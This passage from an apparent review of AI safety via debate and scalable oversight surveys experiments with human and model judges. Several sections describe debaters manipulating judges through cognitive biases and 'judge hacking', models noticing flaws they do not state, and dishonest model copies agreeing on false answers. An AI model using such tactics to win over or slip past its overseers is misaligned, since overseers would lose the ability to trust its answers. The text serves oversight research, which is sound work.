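With help, people found more flaws, and the share of their objections that were valid did not drop noticeably. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that Saunders and colleagues did not consider hard for people.

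They also measured whether a model can state the flaws it can detect. The model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers choose the better one in two ways. The first is to use the model's own estimate of whether each answer contains a flaw. The second is to have the model critique each answer, have a person rate how serious each critique is, and keep the answer with the less serious critique. If choosing by the model's estimates gives better answers than choosing by its critiques, the model is detecting flaws it doesn't state.

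On summaries, the models were better at detecting flaws than at writing critiques that identified them, and this gap stayed about the same size as the models grew. There was also a gap on logic puzzles. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the models' estimates of whether an answer was flawed, perhaps because the critique method had help from a program that knew the right answers and checked each critique. Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own answers more often, even though those answers were harder to criticise.

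Some of the gap may arise because a model can judge an answer without finding a flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model could recognise a particular writer's style and guess that this person makes more mistakes, much as a verifier picks up on a prover's tell. But if the gap reflects real knowledge of flaws, the model resembles Bob in an obfuscated argument, who is confident that Alice is wrong but can't show the judge where. Training on critiques would then push a model towards answers whose flaws its critic can't explain.

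Finally, Saunders and colleagues tested how well a two-statement debate works as a source of reward. Their largest model had to choose between an honest and a misleading summary of the same text. In one method, it wrote several critiques of each summary and based its choice on its own rating of the most helpful critique of each. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the accuracy of asking the model directly whether each summary had a flaw. For this task, the method one level higher in the hierarchy would probably have given a worse training signal than ordinary human feedback. Saunders and colleagues thought that larger models might reverse the result, and that their measure of helpfulness may have favoured nitpicking over serious objections. Kirchner and colleagues later suggested using sneaky provers to train better critics, since these provers supply a stream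 of subtly wrong solutions.

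## Debate experiments with human judges

A critic or debater is useful only if people who read its arguments reach the right verdict more often. Two of the five predictions depend on this: that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that people judge well enough that their judgment is no longer the limiting factor. Barnes and colleagues dropped their plan to count verdicts in the 2019 physics debates, so the first measurements came later.

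### Debates about a hidden story

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces the experimental record back to two tests by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022. Both used hard multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY reading test and gave the judges only limited access to the passage. The first paper, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, was followed by a second that found the same for two-turn debate. In the 2018 theory, an extra turn lets a debate settle harder questions. Two turns leave little room to expose a lie, so these tests are weak evidence against longer debates.

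Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with stronger debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Michael recalled in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), that they hired half of New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hadn't. Each debater argued for a different answer to a question about the story and could show the judge certified quotations from it.

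The baseline was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The researchers made that answer wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Judges also found consultancy considerably harder, because they couldn't tell whether the adviser was lying. They did worse when skilled people replaced weak AI systems as advisers.

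Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden text but used language models as debaters. Debate again beat consultancy for both human and model judges, even among the verdicts that judges were most confident about. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the advisers did.

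We would expect this pattern if lying is harder than refuting a lie, because greater skill then helps the honest side more. But Michael pointed out that the judge model agreed with its adviser about 90% of the time, so part of the decline for advisers came from an unusually gullible judge.

### What a hidden text measures

Suppose the question is why a character left town, and the story mentions on its ninth page that she had sold her house a month earlier. An honest debater quotes that sentence, which the judge understands as well as anyone. The debater's only advantage is having read the story, which would take the judge about half an hour. In consultancy, an adviser defending the wrong answer leaves the sentence out, and there is no opponent to quote it.

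Much of the gain over consultancy may therefore come from having a second person look for evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the earlier results this way, and adds that consultancy is an artificially weak baseline when the adviser has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse. Certified quotations also limit a liar to selecting and interpreting real evidence, as the pixels did in the 2018 experiment.

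A supervisor of a more capable system may instead have all the evidence but be unable to follow the reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than having seen more of the evidence. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on tasks without a hidden text, using models as judges, and found that its advantage was smaller and less consistent.

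Finding evidence is still part of supervision. A lawyer without time to read a 200-page contract would be glad to have the one ruinous clause pointed out. The theorems also end with the judge reading one small piece of a large object. The theory therefore depends on people being able to use a decisive piece of evidence once someone shows it to them, and the hidden-text experiments test whether they can. The experiments leave out the earlier stage in most of the theorems, where the debaters reach that piece by narrowing down a disagreement over many rounds.

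### Judges who already hold a view

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment began with no strong opinion about the story, whereas Irving, Christiano and Amodei had worried most about judges with strong opinions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy for two groups of human judges, one with mainstream beliefs and one with sceptical beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better, although people gained less from it than in the 2026 experiment.

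That experiment had 507 human judges and covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life and exascale computing. The judges first chose between a true and a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. They then chose between two narrower statements on the same topic, one of them true. After either reading a debate about those two statements or questioning a single adviser, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. Each debater wrote three speeches of at most 100 words. The experiment hid no information from the judges, who were limited only by their own knowledge and their agreement not to look anything up.

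| Protocol and starting belief | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 18.8% | 21.9% |

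Overall, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it near 50% (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Consultancy changed more minds, but about equally in both directions. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did.

The 57.6% figure should be treated with caution because the debate group happened to start ten points behind the consultancy group. It finished nine points ahead, but with groups this small, a gap of that size in final accuracy would arise by chance about one time in four. About 230 other people read the same kind of debate before a group discussion, and they gained less from the reading, 11 points in one condition and under four in the other. Across all three conditions, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%,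 which is probably a better estimate of the effect.

The setup also made lying harder than in the original game, where a debater can choose the easiest lie to defend. The researchers assigned the false statement and required the debater to keep to the false general belief behind it. In one debate about American policy in the 1970s, the honest side said that a ban on supersonic flights over land had kept Concorde off profitable routes. Its opponent, committed to the view that no such aircraft worked, answered that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Any judge who had heard of Concorde could tell which side was right. Carro and colleagues accept that their results describe average performance, not the worst case.

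The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read one debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the uncertainty range is 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing. The researchers think the benefit transfers because people who answered the question they had just read about had similar accuracy. The comparison is too imprecise to show this, since the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction.

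### People compared with model judges

The same debates improved accuracy much less for most of the language models that acted as judges. Without any preparation, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 78.9% after it, a drop that could be chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. The researchers also instructed some of the model judges to hold the false general belief, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, whereas people with false beliefs had more than doubled their accuracy.

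This contrast, which gives the paper its title, may reflect differences in prior knowledge and instructions rather than in how well people and models judge. A person who has never heard of exascale computing learns something from a debate about it. The models probably knew the facts from their training data, so those without instructions had little to learn, and those with instructions may have been playing the part they were given. Carro and colleagues mention both possibilities.

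Going by the models' starting scores, someone who asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the answer and believed it would have been right about 85% of the time. People who read a debate and decided for themselves were right 59% of the time. This doesn't make debate useless, since it is meant for systems that nobody has reason to trust, but the judges were still far from extracting the information the debaters had.

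Recchia and colleagues built their experiments around this comparison. In the first, 192 people answered questions on which an early version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always right. Everyone could talk to the model, and half the participants first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

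In the second experiment, people checked long answers from the same model by searching the web, and some also had the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They found a simple strategy that could explain part of that success: people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy works less well as models' knowledge comes to include everything their supervisors know.

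Deferring to an adviser who is wrong half the time is worthless, so that baseline is easy to beat. If the adviser is right three times in four, judges using a protocol must be more than 75% accurate to do better than they would by simply agreeing.

### Debaters who exploit biases

In all these experiments the debaters argued as well as they could, but nobody asked them to look for weaknesses in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked debaters to do this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the real culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Both had the full story and were told not to invent facts. The judge saw only the six-turn debate.

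The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four styles:

- **Anchoring** puts a favourable piece of information early, so that it colours what follows.
- **Verbosity** makes the speech longer and adds one more supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** are errors such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- **Jargon** uses technical or legal language that adds no substance.

They applied each style sometimes to the honest side and sometimes to the dishonest one. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. So if judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would choose the side with the manipulated speeches. All four styles shifted verdicts in the same direction, by 7 to 11 points, but there were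 too few judges to establish the effect of any single style.

The false answer won about 42% of the debates that produced the 57.6% figure above. The same 8.6-point gain would raise that to 51% and eliminate the honest side's advantage. This assumes that the effect carries over from detective stories to science and that the honest side doesn't use the same tricks.

These styles can help whichever side adopts them, so honest debaters could use them too. If training made both debaters verbose and full of jargon, the effects might largely cancel out, leaving debates that are unpleasant to read but no less accurate. The first prediction fails only if the styles help lies more than they help the truth. The main analysis pools the two cases, so it can't show whether this happens.

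There are other reasons to read the result cautiously. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had moved the verdict of at least one of six language models and hadn't moved any of them the other way, so every manipulation in the sample had already worked on a model. Training would select for success much more strongly, so real manipulation could be worse. The longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, but they also contained an extra reason, so judges may have been responding partly to the argument itself.

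The judges' ordinary performance was more worrying. They were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which on average is barely better than a coin toss. Kovařík and Carey had suggested that such a gap is a sign of an unreliable debate. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also have arisen because the latter two were more misleading.

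Only about 30% of judges could say which side had used the manipulation. They chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Perhaps judges could learn to look for such evidence, although those who did so may just have been better at detective puzzles.

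### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Biases like these matter more to the theory than their size suggests, because debaters can steer a debate toward questions the judge gets wrong, as with the judge who thought 91 was prime. Suppose the judge is a lawyer who misreads 1% of a contract's clauses, and each debate ends with the lawyer reading one clause. If the mistakes are random, the honest side loses about one debate in a hundred, but if the lawyer always misreads the same clauses, a dishonest debater who knows which ones can win every time.

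*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formalizes the difference. It treats the person as a function *H* that gives each question a probability distribution over answers, and the rest of the procedure as a machine *M* that can only put questions to *H*. *M* can repeat a question and average the answers to reduce noise, but if *H* is consistently wrong about the question, repeating it gives the same wrong answer.

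Irving has described debate as a fast way of evaluating a huge computation whose smallest steps are questions to people. The argument for safety requires that the full computation give a safe result even when its steps are slightly wrong, and that training produce a system that gives such a result. Systematic bias in people's answers can make the computation's result unsafe, however well the training works. This is why *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" as a separate condition, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

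Such an error occurred in the 2026 experiment. Judges who started with the false general belief improved a great deal, but even after the debate they were right at most 48% of the time in every version of the protocol. If most judges of some question hold the same false belief, the lie wins most of the debates, and training will reward it. The average gain in accuracy hides this because the researchers balanced the sample between true and false beliefs, which no one does for a real question.

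Winning this way is called judge hacking. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and called for solutions. In a broader paper, *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues named biased and context-sensitive judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with limits on attention and expertise. They considered the reliability of such judgements strikingly under-examined, given how much of AI training depends on them.

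### Whether juries help

One proposed solution is to use several judges. The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If *n* judges (an odd number) vote independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

A majority vote amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, as people with false beliefs were after reading a debate, the majority is right only about 11% of the time.

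Carro and colleagues tested small juries by forming 72 groups of three after the fact, each made up of people who had read the same debate, and counting their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study.

Most of the improvement came from the debate. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time should produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, which almost exactly matches the result. Majority voting amplified both true and false starting beliefs. When most members started with the true general belief, the majority was right 83% of the time after the debate, compared with 42% when most started with the false one.

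Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four people who discussed a debate for up to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved by only three points, which could easily be due to chance.

Discussion among language-model judges can work poorly when the judges are too similar. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to adopt the majority view, and a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (25.8% versus 17.7% of the time in panels of three). Increasing the panel from three copies to seven made no reliable difference. In panels of seven made up of different models with different assigned backgrounds, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

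A jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata expected. This variety is hard to arrange deliberately. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems which share training data and methods will tend to share errors too. One could recruit human judges with different beliefs about a topic, but nobody knows which beliefs lead to the mistake on a question that nobody can answer.

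Another option is to discard uncertain verdicts. When the researchers kept only verdicts given with a confidence of 75 or higher, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A cut-off of 85 raised it to 75% and left about a quarter of the verdicts. Training can probably still work with that many discarded, but the filter doesn't remove confident mistakes.

### How closely these debates resemble the theory

The UK AI Security Institute explains scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. The debaters in the theorems do this when they narrow a dispute. In the recent experiments with human judges, each side made a few speeches about the whole question without reducing it to easier ones, and the judge read all of the speeches. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is about this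 looser kind of debate.

Accuracy of about 60% would be far too low at the end of a long recursive debate, where an honest debater may need a judge who is at least 99% sure of a single statement. But the question at the end should be much easier than the one at the start, as "Is 15 prime?" is easier than counting the primes, so people might answer it almost perfectly. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's accuracy on final questions chosen by debaters who were trying to find the ones people get wrong.

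The tasks also needed little reasoning. Carro and colleagues describe theirs as structurally simple, and difficult because the content was unfamiliar rather than because it took many steps. A dishonest debater with 300 words can't hide one false statement among thousands, so the tactic that stopped the physics debates could not appear. Irving has said that oversight experiments since then have been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect it, and he hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets built to provoke it.

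In 2023, Michael and colleagues raised a related doubt about their own success. There might be a strategy that reliably defeats honest debaters but that their students did not find, or the students may have given up too easily. On some questions, both sides' best arguments may also be too complicated for the judge to follow, so the debate ends in a stalemate.

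## Debate experiments with weaker models as judges

Experiments with human judges are slow, and researchers can't choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters. With a small language model as the judge, they can run thousands of debates and set the gap in ability. Models are imperfect substitutes for human judges, since Carro and colleagues found that the same debates helped people more than they helped most models. In most of this work, the debaters are also existing models prompted to debate but not trained to win, so the results can't show what training would produce.

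### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

In the hidden-text experiment of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such gains depend on the hidden text, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. Of its nine tasks, three hid an article from the judge and six, including mathematics, logic and university-level science, had no hidden text.

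Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Comparing a judge who sees a debate with one who answers the question alone is a harder test.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
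| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Even when debate helped with a hidden article, judges did better still if they could read the article themselves.

Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose its own answer, which is closer to how developers would use it. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge about as often when its answer was wrong as when it was right, so training on those verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. With an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones.

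Every debater argued more successfully for true answers than for false ones, as we would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and stronger debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly.

Gemma 7B's results suggest that a judge needs some minimum ability to benefit from debate. The 2018 prediction was that a judge above that minimum would no longer limit how well debate works, which these results don't show. When Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, they traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge hadn't made use of the point.

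### When a critic helps

*Inference-time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026) found that debate often made judges worse. The debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and each was judged by a smaller model from its own family. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. Judges generally did as well or better when they saw only the proposed answers.

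The worst failures came when the two debaters each proposed an incorrect program. In one such setup the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako's explanation is that a judge who sees two confident sides answering each other's objections assumes one of them must be right.

Three months later, some stronger models did much better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the same two researchers and Naman Goyal had one copy of a model, the proposer, solve a problem. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view. A weaker judge then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution in both cases. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems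 and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning about grid patterns.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.8 out of 100. The last column below gives the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

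| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
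| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them. The case for debate starts from this difference, but the difference didn't predict where debate would help. For debate to help, the critic also had to be better at classifying solutions than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In the last two pairings, the critic was essentially no better at classifying solutions, and judges checked less once a critic was present.

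*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a success and a failure of debate. In the success, the problem asked for a tree with *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. With a critic, who pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the judge worked through the case, which is impossible because three points give a total of at least 5, and rejected the program.

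In the failure, gpt-oss-120B correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0 that was not in the program, and confidently dismissed the objection.

The June 2026 revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?* casts more doubt on how well the judges checked the critic. As a judge, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some drop is expected because the critic's mistakes fall on harder problems, but the researchers thought the judges were probably often "rubber stamping" the critic. Judges in the three successful pairings also scored within three points of the critic, so developers who trusted the critic could have got nearly the same labels by asking it directly.

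A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The critic may agree with the proposer and is not assigned a false position to defend. The researchers accepted that their format is not adversarial and said they hoped to train models in both kinds of debate. The experiment therefore tests whether a weaker judge can use an honest objection, which debate also requires, but it provides little evidence about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

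The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree. In plain accuracy, debate still beat consultancy in the three successful pairings, by 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points, though these gains were smaller than those in macro-F1. Results were less encouraging in three mathematics pairings that the researchers added later. Debate clearly beat consultancy in two of them, but in two of the three, judges who saw only the solution did as well as or better than judges who read a debate. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy there arose because the proposer's one-sided speeches in consultancy made judges perform worse. In the three successful code and logic pairings, debate also beat the solution-only baseline, by 15 to 19 points.

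The original study had only five pairings, so the researchers called their explanation a well-supported hypothesis, "not a law established at scale". In each pairing, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, so the data can't show how much each matters. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may share blind spots.

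The original post says the successful judges were "above a capabilities threshold", meaning the minimum needed for debate to be useful, which is a weaker claim than the threshold predicted in 2018. The successful pairings partly fit the 2018 prediction, because judges that scored nearly as well as their critics would probably have gained more from a better critic than from judging better. But the minimum doesn't seem to be a level of skill at the task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the logic puzzles and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a judge's tendency to check may matter as much as its skill.

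### Do more rounds help?

In theory, rebuttals should allow a debate to settle harder questions than a solution and a single critique can. In the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals did not measurably change the judges' scores, and their verdicts stayed the same 94–99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that a rebuttal round did raise accuracy, but on only ten coding questions.

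These results give the prediction about rounds almost no support, but they are a weak test of it. A single failing input proves a program incorrect. Once the critic has named *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the judge can work out the rest, and the proposer has nothing useful to add. In theory, more rounds help only when the question needs them, as in the debate about counting primes, where each challenge narrows the dispute. The rebuttals in these experiments instead argued about the whole solution again.

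Current models may also be unable to use extra rounds. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of turns, and he concluded that current experiments don't yet show how debate between much stronger systems would go. If he is right, extra rounds could fail to help even on questions that need them. A proper test would use questions that one objection can't settle, and debaters who can sustain an argument long enough to settle them.

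### Wider gaps between judge and debater

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They tried 13 language models as both debaters and judges, with 20 questions from each of four datasets and three rounds per debate. Each model received two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for judging (*E*_J) and one for debating (*E*_D). The ratings give the judge's chance of success:

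$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_D-E_J)/400}}.$$

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On three of the four datasets, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but debating ratings hardly changed with general rating. They found this promising because it suggests that a specialised judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters. They had also expected debating ratings to stay flat, because debaters argue against each other.

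"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points stronger than the judge in general ability. At that gap, people on Chatbot Arena should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. The estimates for three other oversight games, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a program, were between 9.4% and 13.5%. But a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is therefore barely better than guessing, even though it allows for a chain of models, each supervising a slightly stronger one. It is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

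In Engels and colleagues' general model, skill at a game stays flat until a player has some minimum ability, then rises, then levels off when more ability no longer helps. For judges, the point where skill levels off would be something like the 2018 threshold. The paper's estimate for debate assumes no levelling-off and falls towards 50% as the gap grows, which means that the judge's ability still limits the result.

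### Resolving disagreements cooperatively

If weak judges can't decide between two stronger models, the models could try to settle the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), using 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In each round, both models identify the point causing their disagreement, then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

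| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Cooperative resolution | 62.1% |

Choosing between the two models' answers at random would be right 50% of the time, so these judges gained nothing from the arguments in a debate. Always believing the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly better than cooperative resolution, but it requires knowing which model is stronger.

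Jiang and colleagues proved that cooperative resolution does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is reasonably accurate. The reason is simple if we ignore small errors and assume that a judge is right with the same probability *q* whenever the models still disagree. Debaters can't change sides, so the judge's accuracy after a debate is *q*. Cooperative resolution therefore does better exactly when

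$$\Pr[\text{the models are right}\mid\text{they agree}]>q.$$

A judge with no relevant ability has *q* = 1/2, so cooperative resolution beats debate if the models agree on the right answer more often than on the wrong one. As the judge improves, *q* rises and debate catches up. Cooperative resolution with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers did 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges and about three points worse for stronger ones. This supports a threshold of judge ability above which debate is the better choice, but it doesn't show that judge quality stops mattering above that threshold, and the evidence comes from three judge models and one pair of advisers.

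The cooperative method also leaves the judge little to do. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge then accepted their answer in all but two of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and say that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't. That assumption removes the main reason for having a judge. If two copies of a dishonest model agreed on a false answer, a judge who almost always accepts agreed answers would accept it. Debate at least gives one of the copies a reason to object.

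## Training models to win debates

Most debaters in these experiments were existing models prompted to debate, with no training towards the optimal play that the theorems assume. Several groups have since tested whether training can bring models closer to it.

In self-play training, one model debates itself on many questions, playing both Alice and Bob, and a judge decides each debate. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of statements that won and less likely to produce the kinds that lost. As Alice's answers improve, Bob has to find better objections, which forces Alice to improve further. Irving and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because each player always faces an opponent of about its own strength. The only reward is the judge's verdict, so training doesn't require an answer key, but the model gets the same reward when it wins by judge hacking.

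### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude 2 to win debates about questions from the QuALITY reading test. Only the debaters could see the passage, and neither saw the other's argument. Training made the debaters more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not clearly rise with their skill. Accuracy did rise, from 73.1% to 77.7%, when the researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, which developers won't have for the questions that matter most.

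*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from training the debaters alone. The researchers used the same reading test and a small debater model, Llama 3 8B. Each side had to defend an assigned answer in two speeches, and the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the speeches and the quotations in them. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches, played the debate out from both, and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

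The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. Debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated their first speech in their second. The debaters' success also carried over to a judge they had never trained against. The consultants' success carried over much less, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

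However, very little of the benefit came from refuting lies. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after hearing a single consultant. But it was right 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for different answers without seeing each other's arguments. Debates with one round of speeches, where nobody could reply, did as well as debates with two. The training made judges more accurate, as hoped in the 2018 paper, but mostly by giving them better evidence from both sides.

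This experiment also forced one debater to defend the wrong answer, so it couldn't show whether a model would learn to choose the right one. Experiments in 2026 came closer to the 2018 game by having Alice propose her own solution to a problem and measuring how often that solution was correct.

### A cheap substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, and a failed run may have failed for reasons that have nothing to do with debate. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, therefore imitated the effect of training by generating many attempts and keeping the ones that won. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then scored how convincing each solution was after the exchange. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after critique *c*, perfect selection would pick

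$$\max_a\,\min_c\; J(a,c),$$

which is the solution that best survives its most damaging critique. The researchers used a milder version that mostly kept the best of about ten samples. Even so, it took more than 50,000 model calls and about $500 per question, so the study covered only 28 questions in coding, abstract puzzles and formal mathematics.

When the researchers selected solutions by the judge's score alone, the coding solutions became more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this in coding and also helped in mathematics. A rebuttal from Alice further raised accuracy on coding and puzzles but lowered it on mathematics. Giving Alice more time to think helped more than a debate in mathematics.

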